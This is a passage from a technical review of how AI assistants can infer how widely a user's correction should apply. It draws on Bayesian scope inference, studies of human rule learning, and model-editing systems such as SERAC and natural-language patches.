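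The game is seriously limited as evidence about scope, though, because the value of each kind of shape stayed the same through all ten levels. A teacher who wrote "Yellow is bad" always meant it for every later level. Sumers and colleagues therefore show how people phrase lasting preferences, but not how they would distinguish them from temporary ones. The same group later compared instructions with descriptions directly, in an experiment that bears on how a listener should infer scope.

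### What a correction implies about the rule

Even a correction that names no situation gives some information about when it applies. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, apply this idea to a robot that wipes tables. Marker needs firm, quick strokes, while almonds need gentle, slow ones so that they don't scatter. If the teacher says "no, wipe almonds gently", the robot can conclude that it has just wiped almonds, even if it didn't know what almonds were. It can also conclude that it wasn't gentle, since otherwise the teacher would have had nothing to correct.

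"No, do it quickly" is harder, because it doesn't say what about the situation calls for speed. Appelgren and Lascarides simulate the problem with coloured shapes in place of almonds and marker. If the object is a red square, the correction fits three rules:

- do it quickly when the object is red
- do it quickly when the object is square
- do it quickly when the object is both red and square

"Keep it short", written under an email to a client, is ambiguous in the same way. It applies to the current draft under any interpretation, because a correction has to be relevant to what the learner just did.

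To choose between the rules, the simulated learner counts the evidence for each one (*α*) and against it (*β*). Its confidence in a rule is *α*/(*α* + *β*). The correction adds to *α* for all three rules. If the learner later acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", that adds to *β* for the first rule, because red things evidently don't always call for speed. Approval in other situations thus shows the learner where the rule stops. When half of the rules came from incomplete corrections, a learner that ignored "yes" made 13 mistakes in 100 situations, compared with 11 for the full version. When every correction stated its rule in full, it made 7, compared with 5.

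The rise from 5 mistakes to 11 may not be due to incomplete corrections, because the second set of tasks was harder to begin with. A learner that acted at random also made about twice as many mistakes in that set, 31 compared with 16. The experiment shows that a learner can recover a rule from incomplete corrections, but not how many extra mistakes incomplete corrections cause.

The teacher was also a program. It corrected every mistake, answered "yes" when there was no mistake, and kept the same preferences throughout. Real users often say nothing, and someone who doesn't complain about a long email may have liked it, put up with it, or not read it. Every correction also came from a lasting rule, and the learner was built on that assumption, so it never had to infer whether a correction applied only once.

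### What users write to chatbots

Records of real conversations show what users do when nobody has set up a game. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. After they removed offensive and non-English ones, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback. They sorted the 101 cases they found into five categories:

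- 37 in which the user repeated or rephrased the request
- 24 in which the user asked for clarification
- 18 in which the user pointed out an error and said something about it or how to fix it
- 13 in which the user only said that the answer was wrong
- 9 in which the user approved or said thank you

Most of these messages would give an assistant very little evidence of scope. In the largest group, the user just asks again. A bare "That's incorrect" is like "Not a good move" in the game, and only the 18 cases with an explanation resemble the descriptions that carried over so well. Approval, which the simulated learner needed to find the limits of a rule, is the rarest. The source of the chats may partly explain this. People used the site largely to try out and compare models, and the models had no memory of earlier chats, so users had no reason to say how long a correction should last.

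Don-Yehiya and colleagues define feedback as something that refers to the model's last response, so their categories don't record whether the user also meant it to apply to later responses.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories but labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of what users wrote was feedback. To test whether a model can learn from this feedback, they had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either after seeing the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained smaller models on the results.

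The results were mixed. With conversations from WildChat, another public collection, the small model Vicuna scored 6.86 on a set of short test questions after training on answers that took the complaint into account, and 6.38 after training on answers that didn't. On longer, more detailed requests, which were scored on a different scale, it did worse after the first kind of training (23.38) than after the second (27.97). Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

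Scope can help explain that suggestion. In one of the paper's examples of feedback, a user asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Training on the improved answer teaches the model to label the axis whenever anyone makes the original request. That is fine for axis labels, which nearly everyone wants, but training on a complaint like "shorter, please" applies one person's wish to everyone. The experiment didn't separate the two kinds of complaint, so it can't show how much of the mixed result comes from applying feedback too broadly.

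The study that comes closest to labelling scope is *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). The researchers wanted to keep feedback that would improve an answer for anyone and discard feedback that reflected one person's taste or circumstances, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question, and it labelled 47.9% as applying to all. A human annotator checked 165 of the labels, marked 86.1% as correct and 7.3% as wrong, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

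If that figure is roughly right, about half of what users complain about is specific to them. But the label only covers whether feedback applies to other users asking the same question. A personal assistant with a memory also has to judge whether it applies when the same user asks something different. The instructions to the model give "Make it shorter" as an example of feedback that should not apply to everyone, which is reasonable but doesn't help the assistant decide whether the user who typed it also wants tomorrow's email to be short.

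The rest of the study concerns whether feedback helps a model repair the answer that prompted it. In 1,000 real cases, the larger of two models fixed the problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate because another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Users' corrections still seem to contain information that the models lack. The test did not cover whether the repair should extend to other requests.

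None of these three studies of chatbot feedback labels the situations in which a user wanted a correction to apply. We therefore have no direct evidence of how users signal scope to an assistant, and have to extrapolate from studies that used invented animals, children's games and coloured shapes. "Emails" plausibly signals a wider scope than "this email", but nobody has measured how much wider when people are correcting an assistant. A direct study wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could stop users just after a correction, show them a few later requests, including some near-scope ones, and ask which ones the change should apply to.

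## How can a listener infer scope from what was said and when?

Users rarely state the scope of a correction, but the situation in which they make it and the way they word it both give some information. A listener can combine these clues by treating each possible scope as a hypothesis and asking how well it explains what happened. Bayes' rule shows how. If *h* is a possible scope and *d* is the evidence, then

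*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) · *P*(*h*)

The prior, *P*(*h*), is the probability the listener gave to scope *h* before hearing the correction. The likelihood, *P*(*d* | *h*), is the probability that the user would have made this correction in this situation if *h* were the scope she wanted. The listener multiplies the two for each possible scope and rescales the results so that they add to one.

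### Three possible scopes

Suppose the user who said "Too long. Keep it short" about a client email makes 200 requests a month. Fifty are for emails, and 20 of those emails go to clients. The assistant considers three scopes (client emails, all emails and all requests) and initially treats them as equally likely.

All three scopes include the email she complained about, so her complaint doesn't rule any of them out, but it fits some better than others. Suppose her corrections are a random sample from the true scope, so that each of its *n* situations has a 1/*n* probability of being the one she complains about. The probability of a complaint about this particular email is then 1/20 if she means client emails, 1/50 if she means all emails, and 1/200 if she means all requests. Dividing each by their total, 0.075, gives 0.667 for client emails, 0.267 for all emails and 0.067 for all requests.

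Each further correction multiplies the likelihood by 1/*n* again. After *k* independent corrections,

*P*(*h* | *k* corrections) ∝ *P*(*h*) / *n*ᵏ

for any scope that includes every situation she corrected, and zero for any scope that leaves one out. Psychologists call this the size principle: of the hypotheses that fit the examples, the smallest gains the most from each new one.

| Scope | Requests a month | After one correction on a client email | After three |
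|---|---|---|---|
| Client emails | 20 | 0.667 | 0.939 |
| All emails | 50 | 0.267 | 0.060 |
| All requests | 200 | 0.067 | 0.001 |

The assistant applies the correction less widely the more often she repeats it because every complaint is about a client email. If she wanted everything shorter, all three complaints would be about client emails only one time in a thousand. If her second complaint is instead about an internal email, "client emails" is ruled out, and the probability of "all emails" rises to 0.941.

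*Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes the same pattern in a study of word learning. Children aged three and four who heard a new word for one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, while those who heard it for three Dalmatians used it only for Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

### When corrections aren't a random sample

The calculation goes wrong if the user has only ever asked for client emails. Every complaint would then be about a client email, whatever scope she had in mind. All three hypotheses predict this equally well, so each keeps its prior probability of one third, however many times she complains. An assistant that used the size principle anyway would be 94% sure of the narrow scope after three complaints, with no evidence for it. This could easily happen with new users, or with people who use an assistant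 for one job at a time.

Better evidence comes from a long internal email that she accepted. Suppose she complains about half of the drafts she finds too long, and has complained about one client email but let two long internal emails pass without comment. If her scope includes internal emails, the chance that she would say nothing about either is ½ × ½, or one quarter. If it doesn't, she is certain to say nothing. If the three scopes start out equally likely, the probability of "client emails" rises from 0.333 to 0.667, and that of each wider scope falls to 0.167. If she complains about only one in ten of the drafts she finds too long, the same silence raises the probability of "client emails" to just 0.382.

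The assistant's own behaviour also affects which complaints it can receive. If it shortens every email after the first complaint, the user never gets to show whether she would have accepted a long internal one. If it shortens only client emails, any further complaint about length will probably concern something other than client emails. To interpret later corrections, an assistant therefore needs a record of the requests it received and what it did with them, as well as the corrections themselves.

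### How people judge how far a rule extends

People seem to use something like the size principle when they learn rules from examples. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that it can help explain the fine distinctions people draw between what a rule forbids and what it allows. In their test, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. If every example involved someone whose action caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to similar acts, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. They counted such failures as violations only if the examples had included some.

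The size principle only partly explains why people infer that a rule covers acts but not omissions. Under that principle, a rule covering both should have produced some examples of each. But Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants inferred a rule about acts from a single example, which is too few for the lack of omissions to be much of a coincidence. They suggest that people have learned from earlier rules that most rules concern acts, and expect the same of a new one. If so, much of the inference comes from the prior.

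In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) tested the size principle with numbers. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually divided into two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon, for example. A video then labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

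The researchers varied how much of the island's population belonged to the group in the video. If the rule covers everyone, four violators in a row from that group would be a striking coincidence when the group is 20% of the population, but unsurprising when it is 80%. The table compares participants' answers with those of two simple Bayesian learners. One starts with equal probabilities for a narrow and a broad rule, and the other starts with a 71% probability of a broad rule.

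| Group's share of the island | Learner starting at 50% | Learner starting at 71% | Participants who extended the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 50% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | 71% |

When everyone on the island belonged to one group, the four violations gave no information about outsiders, so the 71% in that condition roughly measures what participants expected beforehand. A learner that starts with the same expectation closely matches participants when the group is 80% of the population. When the group is small, however, the learner becomes far more confident than participants did that the rule is narrow.

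Partington and colleagues attribute participants' broad readings to a prior bias towards inclusive rules. If everyone shared the same prior, that bias can't be the only reason, because no single prior fits all four rows. Participants may also have doubted that the four violators were a random sample.

If users expect an assistant to generalize as a person would, the 0.939 in the email example may be too high. Someone who has complained three times about client emails might be surprised that her assistant still writes long internal ones. However, the island experiment tested which people a rule covers, and nobody has run an equivalent experiment on which kinds of request a correction covers. The ability to use group size when inferring scope also takes time to develop. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, gave the task to 120 children and found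 that seven- and eight-year-olds took group size into account, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone.

*Learning social rules* raises a different objection. It accepts that cautious generalization makes sense for arbitrary rules, but points out that a learner can also ask what a rule is for and extend it to cases where it would serve the same purpose. Bayes' rule can allow for this if the assistant's list of scopes includes one based on the purpose, such as "emails to people who read on a phone", and gives it a high prior. But the assistant has to think of that scope first, because counting can't add it to the list.

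### Instructions and descriptions

The calculation so far uses only the situations in which the corrections occurred. The wording is also evidence, because people choose their words partly according to how much future behaviour they want to influence. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models this choice with a guide who helps a tourist pick mushrooms. Only the guide knows how a mushroom's colour and texture affect its value. For example, spots add one point and blue subtracts two. The guide can see the patch where the tourist is about to pick, but not the patches the tourist may visit later.

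The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spots are worth one point". A literal listener follows an instruction by taking that mushroom if it is there and picking at random otherwise. When given a description, it updates its estimate of that one feature's value and uses the new estimate in every patch.

The guide, or speaker, considers how well a literal listener would do after each possible remark and tends to choose the remark with the highest utility:

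*U* = (1/*H*) · *U*(present) + (1 − 1/*H*) · *U*(future)

*U*(present) is the listener's expected reward in the visible patch, and *U*(future) is the average reward over the patches it might meet later. The horizon, *H*, is the number of choices the remark has to guide. If *H* is 1, only the visible patch counts. If *H* is 4, later patches get three quarters of the weight.

Instructions work best under close supervision because they can name the best option. In the simulations, they earned an average of 1.75 points in the visible patch, the highest possible. But each patch contains only three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so an instruction to take one kind is useless in two thirds of later patches. Descriptions apply much more widely. In one simulated case, a speaker with a short horizon directed the listener to the spotted red mushroom. With a longer horizon, the speaker described blue,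 and with the longest, it described green, a color that made no difference in the visible patch but mattered most elsewhere.

Users have similar reasons to choose between an order and a description. Someone editing a draft with an assistant can give it an order and correct the next draft. If she is about to let the assistant answer her email unsupervised for a week, a description will help her more.

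A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the remark to the values that would have led a speaker to choose it. It usually doesn't know the horizon, so it has to infer that as well. If *u* is the remark, *s* the visible patch and *w* the values of the features, then

*P*(*w* | *u*, *s*) ∝ Σ *P*(*u* | *w*, *s*, *H*) · *P*(*H*) · *P*(*w*)

where the sum runs over the possible horizons. An instruction makes a short horizon more likely, so the listener draws cautious conclusions about other patches. A description suggests a long horizon and supports broader ones. The occasion can also affect *P*(*H*). A remark made just before the user hands over a week of email probably has a longer horizon than the same remark made halfway through a draft.

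The horizon is not quite the same as scope, because it specifies how many choices a remark should guide but not which ones. Each feature also keeps the same value throughout, as in the earlier game with coloured shapes, so a listener that infers a short horizon concludes only that it has learned little about other patches. To represent a user who likes short client emails and long internal ones, the model would need a separate feature for the combination "short and to a client".

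### What people told the tourists

Sumers and colleagues tested the model by asking 119 people to act as guides. They analysed the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks, each of whom advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 remarks. Each tourist's itinerary had one visible patch, followed by zero, one or three unknown patches. Participants chose their remarks from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions.

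People mostly gave instructions when the tourist had no further patches to visit, and mostly descriptions otherwise. The first extra patch made the biggest difference, and going from one to three made much less. People evidently adapt the form of a remark to how long the listener will have to act without them.

The researchers then gave the same remarks to several simulated listeners and measured the average reward each could expect in new patches:

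- 0.79 for the literal listener
- 0.83 for a pragmatic listener that always assumed a horizon of 1
- 0.91 for one that always assumed a horizon of 4
- 0.93 for one that knew the true horizon
- 0.94 for one that inferred the horizon

Inferring the horizon was clearly better than assuming a short one, but only slightly better than assuming a long one. It also beat knowing the true horizon by 0.01, which Sumers and colleagues attribute to participants not behaving exactly as the model predicted. When the listeners went on to learn from their own choices, the one that knew the horizon came out ahead, losing 9.42 points over 25 choices compared with always choosing the best mushroom. The listener that inferred the horizon lost 9.55, and a learner with no advice lost 12.14.

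The listener that inferred the horizon gained 0.42 per instruction over the literal listener but lost 0.07 per description. The loss probably arose because speakers in the model exaggerate when that helps the listener, for example by saying that spots are worth two points, while real participants nearly always told the truth. If the same is true of corrections, an assistant gains most from looking for the reason when a user gives an order without one, and can usually take a stated reason literally.

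Assuming a long horizon might do more harm with real users than it did in this experiment, where most tourists had other patches to visit and more than half of the remarks were descriptions. In earlier simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) paired a speaker who cared only about the visible patch with listeners that assumed a longer horizon. These listeners overgeneralized and did worse than the literal one. Listeners that inferred the horizon avoided this risk but drew more cautious conclusions. Much of what users write to chatbots repeats or rephrases a request, so an assistant that treated every such message as lasting guidance would often overgeneralize too.

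An assistant can combine evidence from the wording and the situation by multiplying the likelihoods. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a user is five times as likely to choose a certain wording, perhaps a generic like "Emails should be short", if she means all emails than if she means either of the other two scopes. After one complaint about a client email, this wording would raise the probability that she means all emails from 0.267 to 0.645.

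### When to apply the correction

Suppose the next request is for an internal email. The correction covers it if the scope is "all emails" or "all requests", so the probability that it is in scope is 0.267 + 0.067, or 0.333 using the unrounded values. The assistant may still be right to apply the correction even though this is less than a half, because the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

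Let *p* be the probability that the situation is in-scope, *c*(over) the cost of over-application and *c*(under) the cost of under-application. If the assistant applies the correction, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) · *c*(over). If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* · *c*(under). Applying the correction is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *c*(over) / (*c*(over) + *c*(under))

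Suppose under-applying the correction is three times as bad as over-applying it, because the user is tired of repeating herself. The threshold is then 0.25. After one complaint about a client email, the probability that the correction covers an internal email is 0.333, so the assistant should keep the internal email short. After a second complaint, the probability falls to 0.145, so the assistant should write the internal email at its usual length. After a third, it falls to 0.061. The probability that the correction covers a request for something other than an email stays below the threshold throughout.

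The harm from a wrong guess also varies from one request to the next. A short reply about a meeting time does little harm even if the user would have accepted a longer one, but short handover notes may leave out something a new colleague needs. If over-application is three times as harmful as under-application for the notes, the threshold rises to 0.75, and a single complaint about a client email no longer justifies keeping them short. The formula also assumes that the assistant must either apply the correction or ignore it, but it could write something of medium length or ask the user, though asking has its own downside.

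### Where the numbers would come from

The result depends heavily on the priors. Suppose the assistant had started out 80% sure that the user meant client emails, with 10% for each of the wider scopes. After one complaint, the probability that an internal email is in scope would be 0.059 instead of 0.333, and the assistant would leave it at its usual length. If the assistant had instead started out thinking "all emails" was ten times as likely as either of the other scopes, the probability that an internal email is in scope would be 0.391 even after three complaints about client emails, and the assistant would still shorten internal ones.

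The user's own history is one source of priors. If her earlier corrections about style applied to everything she wrote, the next one probably does too. An assistant that reasoned this way would be doing something like what Ayars and Nichols think people do with rules. For a new user, the assistant would have to rely on what other people meant by similar corrections, and researchers have not yet collected that data. The assistant can estimate the size of each scope from a user's past requests, as long as she keeps asking for similar things.

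The harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate. The assistant can observe some of the harm from under-application, because users repeat their corrections in writing. But over-application is harder for users to notice, so an assistant that estimated both harms from complaints would probably set *c*(over) too low. That would lower the threshold and cause even more over-application.

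## Can a separate classifier decide whether a correction applies?

A scope classifier learns from labelled examples which requests a stored correction covers, so nobody has to choose priors and likelihoods by hand. The best-known one dates from 2022, when language models were much smaller, and researchers tested it mostly on facts. Its results still show which requests a classifier gets wrong.

### How SERAC works

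Mitchell and colleagues built a system called SERAC around an ordinary language model, the base model, which it leaves unchanged. It adds three parts:

- an edit memory, which stores each correction as text
- a scope classifier, which scores a new request against each stored correction
- a counterfactual model, a separate language model that answers as if the correction were true

When a request *x* arrives, the classifier gives every stored correction *z* a score *g*(*z*, *x*) between 0 and 1. SERAC selects the correction with the highest score. If that score is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model answers using both the correction and the request. Otherwise the base model answers as if the memory were empty.

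With the correction about Boris Johnson in memory, a question about which country he leads should score above 0.5 and go to the counterfactual model. A question about which continent a mountain is on should score near zero and get the same answer it would have got without the correction.

Mitchell and colleagues tried two designs for the classifier. The embedding version turns the correction and the request each into a list of numbers and scores them by how close the lists are. This is fast, but it can lose small differences, such as the one between 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths. The cross-attention version processes the two texts together, which takes more computing because it has to process every pair of correction and request. On a fact-checking test, 24.7% of out-of-scope answers changed with the embedding version, compared with 7.4% with cross-attention.

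To train the classifier, the researchers pair each correction with an in-scope request, labelled 1, and an out-of-scope request, labelled 0. Training minimizes the average of

−log *g*(*z*, *x*(in)) − log(1 − *g*(*z*, *x*(out)))

which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. An out-of-scope request that scores 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds only 0.1.

The classifier therefore learns whatever idea of scope the researchers used to choose the examples. For facts, they could generate in-scope examples automatically by rewording a question or deriving another from it. Nobody has a similar procedure for an instruction like "Keep it short". The score also depends only on the two texts, so the classifier can't distinguish users who mean different things by "Keep it short" unless the stored text includes information about the draft or the user.

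### How accurate the classifier was

Two measures describe how well an edited model respects the scope of a correction. Edit success is the share of in-scope inputs for which the edited model gives the desired answer. Drawdown is the share of out-of-scope inputs for which its answer differs from the base model's. In symbols, where *f*(edited) and *f*(base) are the two models and *y* is the desired answer,

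edit success = *P*(*f*(edited)(*x*) = *y* | *x* in-scope)

drawdown = *P*(*f*(edited)(*x*) ≠ *f*(base)(*x*) | *x* out-of-scope)

A perfect system has an edit success of 1 and a drawdown of 0. Drawdown measures over-application. Low edit success can mean that the system under-applied the correction, or that it applied the correction and still got the answer wrong.

On a question-answering test with ten corrections in memory and many difficult inputs, SERAC had an edit success of 0.913 and a drawdown of 0.028. The best competing method had an edit success of 0.515. The researchers also tested SERAC without its counterfactual model, inserting the correction its classifier chose into the base model's input instead. Edit success fell to 0.278, so the base model often failed to use the right correction even when the classifier had found it.

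Mitchell and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy separately:

| Type of input | Question answering | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy in-scope | 0.985 | 0.909 for all in-scope inputs |
| Hard in-scope | 0.855 | (included above) |
| Easy out-of-scope | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Near-scope | 0.967 | 0.706 |

In question answering, the classifier did worst on hard in-scope inputs, such as true-or-false questions whose answers follow from the correction. In fact-checking, it wrongly accepted 29% of near-scope claims as in scope. For example, one stored statement was about how many American football teams had reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and the near-scope claim covered 1995 to 2017.

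The 0.967 for near-scope questions may be too high. To find these questions, the researchers took the 100 most similar to the correction and dropped the closest 50, because some of those might be rewordings of it. That also removed the near-scope questions that looked most like the correction.

One of SERAC's tests did involve behaviour. The corrections told a chatbot what attitude to take to a topic, such as "Topic: singing in the shower. Sentiment: positive". Edit success was 0.991, with no measurable drawdown. But the out-of-scope inputs were about different topics, such as the end of *Game of Thrones*, and the researchers deliberately added no hard cases. This is like testing "Keep client emails short" on requests for poems but never on an email to a colleague.

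### Corrections with a written condition

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, had developers write each correction, or patch, in the form "If *c*, then *q*", where *c* is a condition and *q* is a consequence. For example, their patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" should change how a model reads "The tacos were the bomb" but not "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant".

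A gate, *g*(*x*, *c*), estimates the probability that the condition holds for input *x*. A second component, the interpreter, works out what the output would be if the consequence were true, written *I*(*x*, *q*). The system then mixes this with the original model's output, *f*(*x*):

output = *g*(*x*, *c*) · *I*(*x*, *q*) + (1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)) · *f*(*x*)

Suppose a model gives a restaurant review a 70% chance of being positive, and a patch reads "If service is bad, then label is negative". The patch would reduce that chance to zero. If the gate assigns a 90% probability that the review describes bad service, the final chance of being positive is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%, and the review counts as negative. If the gate assigns only a 20% probability, the final chance is 56%, and the review still counts as positive.

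Mixing in this way could suit a correction about length, but an assistant can't usefully write half an email in Spanish.

Murty and colleagues trained the gate by contrast, on artificial reviews generated from templates. For each review, training raised the gate's output for a condition that held and lowered it for randomly chosen conditions that didn't. The objective to maximize was

log *g*(*x*, *c*) − Σ log *g*(*x*, *c*ⱼ)

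where the *c*ⱼ are the conditions that didn't hold.

In controlled tests of patches that dictate a label, the patched model gave the right label in 100% of cases where the patch applied and kept its original prediction in 100% of cases where it didn't. Putting the patch in front of the input, a form of prompting, scored 68.7% and 63.8% respectively.

The task was harder with real reviews that praised the food and criticized the service, or the reverse. The researchers used patches to specify whether the food or the service should decide the label. The patched model followed the patch 79.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for prompting and 52.1% for the original model. It left 99.4% of its predictions unchanged where the patch didn't apply.

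The comparison with prompting is weak evidence about current assistants because it used T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that was poor at following instructions placed in its input.

Another of their experiments shows what happens when a gate's scores are too high. The task was to decide whether a text describes two people as married. Seven patches together raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65.5 to 72.9. Used alone, six of the seven lowered it, one of them to 49.4. Murty and colleagues explain that the gate often ranked the patches correctly even though its probabilities were unreliable. With all seven available, a more suitable patch could score higher than one that didn't apply. With only one available, the gate applied it where it didn't belong. A user's first correction is like a patch used alone, because the memory holds no other correction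 that might fit a new request better.

These patches also avoid the hardest part of interpreting a user's correction, which is working out when it applies, because the developer writes the condition. A user who says "Keep it short" gives a consequence but no condition. If the system fills in "if the request is for an email" when the user meant only client emails, it will shorten other emails too, even if the gate applies that condition perfectly.

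Another limit of both SERAC and the patching system is that they apply only one correction to each input. That is usually enough for a factual question, but a user who has said both "Keep it short" and "Use British spelling" wants an email that follows both.

### When few requests are in scope

A classifier can have high accuracy on each type of input and still be wrong most of the times it applies a correction. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are in-scope for a correction and 980 are near-scope. With SERAC's accuracies on hard questions, the classifier would apply the correction to about 17 of the in-scope requests (0.855 × 20) and about 32 of the near-scope ones (0.033 × 980). Only about a third of these uses would be correct.

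The classifier would classify 96.5% of the 1,000 requests correctly. But a classifier that never applied the correction would get 98% right, so overall accuracy is a poor guide here.

The number of wrong uses depends heavily on how many of the other 980 requests are near-scope. If only 200 are, and the rest are easy, it falls to about 10. With the fact-checking accuracies and all 980 requests near-scope, it rises to about 288, compared with 18 correct uses.

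SERAC's 0.5 cut-off makes this worse. Its training gave in-scope and out-of-scope examples equal weight, so a score of 0.5 means an even chance only if half of all requests are in-scope. If 2% are, the system should multiply the classifier's odds by 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a probability of 2%, and the score must exceed 0.98 before the correction is more likely than not to apply. This adjustment assumes the classifier's scores were accurate for the balance of examples it was trained on. A stricter cut-off will also miss some of the 17 requests the classifier got right.

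### When rules accumulate

The risk of a wrong use also grows with each correction the system stores. Suppose a user has 40 standing rules, none of which covers the current request, and each has a 1% chance of misfiring. If the misfires are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

so about a third of such requests would trigger a rule that doesn't apply. If the same unusual requests tend to set off several rules at once, the share of affected requests is lower.

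Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, measured this growth for assistants that bring up memories without being asked. They built stores of between 8 and 2,048 past messages and checked how often a system brought something up when nothing in the store was relevant. They set a cut-off on text similarity so that this happened 5% of the time with eight messages. With the same cut-off and 2,048 messages, it happened 87% of the time. The rate rose from 5% to 81% for a model that read the current message together with each of the 20 closest memories, but only from 0.3% to 4% for a language model that read the five closest.

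To keep the overall rate of false alarms at *α* with *N* independent items in memory, each item's own rate can be no higher than

1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*N*) ≈ −ln(1 − *α*)/*N*

Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across 40 rules means allowing about 0.13% per rule. Such a strict cut-off also blocks relevant items. When Chen and Wang reset the similarity cut-off for each memory store size to hold false alarms near 5%, the search found the relevant memory 71% of the time in a store of eight and 8% of the time in a store of 2,048.

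They also proved a limit that applies to any method, including a language model that reads the whole memory. If exactly one stored item is relevant and it is equally likely to be any of the *N*, the chance of finding it is at most

*α* + √(*α*(1 − *α*)*χ*²/*N*)

where *χ*² measures how easily a single relevant item can be told from an irrelevant one. Taking an arbitrary value of 100 for *χ*² and keeping *α* at 5%, the limit is about 39% for 40 items and 10% for 2,048. For five items it comes out above 100%, so it no longer restricts anything.

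This is a good reason to narrow the list before checking it. A system that knows which project a request belongs to can consider only that project's rules, which may leave five candidates instead of 40. Most users also have far fewer corrections than the thousands of messages in the larger stores, so the 87% shows a risk as stores grow but doesn't predict the result for corrections.

Chen and Wang found another problem, which affects corrections with a time limit. On a benchmark of constraints planted in conversations, a similarity-based system fired about 4% of the time after the researchers deleted the constraint, but 14–17% of the time when the constraint remained in the conversation and had been resolved or didn't apply. The text still matched the topic, and similarity can't show whether a constraint has expired. A "No spoilers" rule would cause the same problem once the user has finished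 the novel.

### Tests that never require rejection

To test whether a classifier applies corrections where it shouldn't, a benchmark must include requests to which the correction doesn't apply. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, argues that the standard benchmarks for editing facts don't include such requests.

Singh ran every action his system could take on 1,689 queries from the CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE-CF datasets. The system could recite the stored edit, reason over the retrieved evidence, or reject the edit and answer from the base model's own knowledge. He then compared a perfect router, which always chose an action that worked if there was one, with a fixed policy that recited the edit where possible and otherwise reasoned over the evidence. Both answered 78.74% of the queries correctly, because rejecting the edit was never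 the only action that worked.

This happened because the edit had changed the correct answer to every query from the one the base model had learned. A system that always uses the edit can't over-apply it on such a test.

To check this explanation, Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for about half of the queries. Rejection became the only successful action for 52 of the 1,689 queries, and the possible gain from perfect routing rose from zero to 4.2 percentage points. Among the queries that had lost their edit, the possible gain was 7.85 points. He notes that these cases are artificial, so they don't show how much a good classifier would help in practice.

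Singh's result weakens claims that a better router improved accuracy on questions that all need the edit. This applies to one of his own earlier results, in which a router he trained gained 15.9 points on two parts of MQuAKE-CF. The gain came mostly from stopping a badly tuned gate from interfering, and the fixed policy did equally well without any training, so the gain does not show that the router had learned when to use an edit.

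But Singh goes too far in saying that the benchmarks can't measure the decision at all. The dataset CounterFact includes cases where the edit shouldn't apply. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced it, each record has ten "neighborhood prompts". If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for instance, one of these might test whether the model still places the Louvre there. Singh reports scores on such prompts elsewhere in his paper but doesn't include them in the routing experiment. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) also describes out-of-scope samples in both CounterFact and ZsRE, another common dataset. It calls the ones in ZsRE "unrelated questions", which suggests that they are easy.

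The criticism also doesn't undermine SERAC's main results. Mitchell and colleagues tested their classifier on near-scope inputs and reported drawdown, so a system that always applied the edit would have scored badly. Such a system would also have scored badly in the tests by Murty and colleagues, who checked that predictions stayed the same where a patch didn't apply. SERAC's performance barely fell with 75 edits in memory, but that test is less informative because its out-of-scope questions were random, and random questions seldom resemble any stored edit.

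Routers differ when a test includes enough near-scope cases. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, measured how often several routers correctly left an edit unused. On CounterFact, a router based on embedding similarity did so only 49% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a small network trained partly on near-scope examples and 98% for a rule that only checked for the name of the edit's subject.

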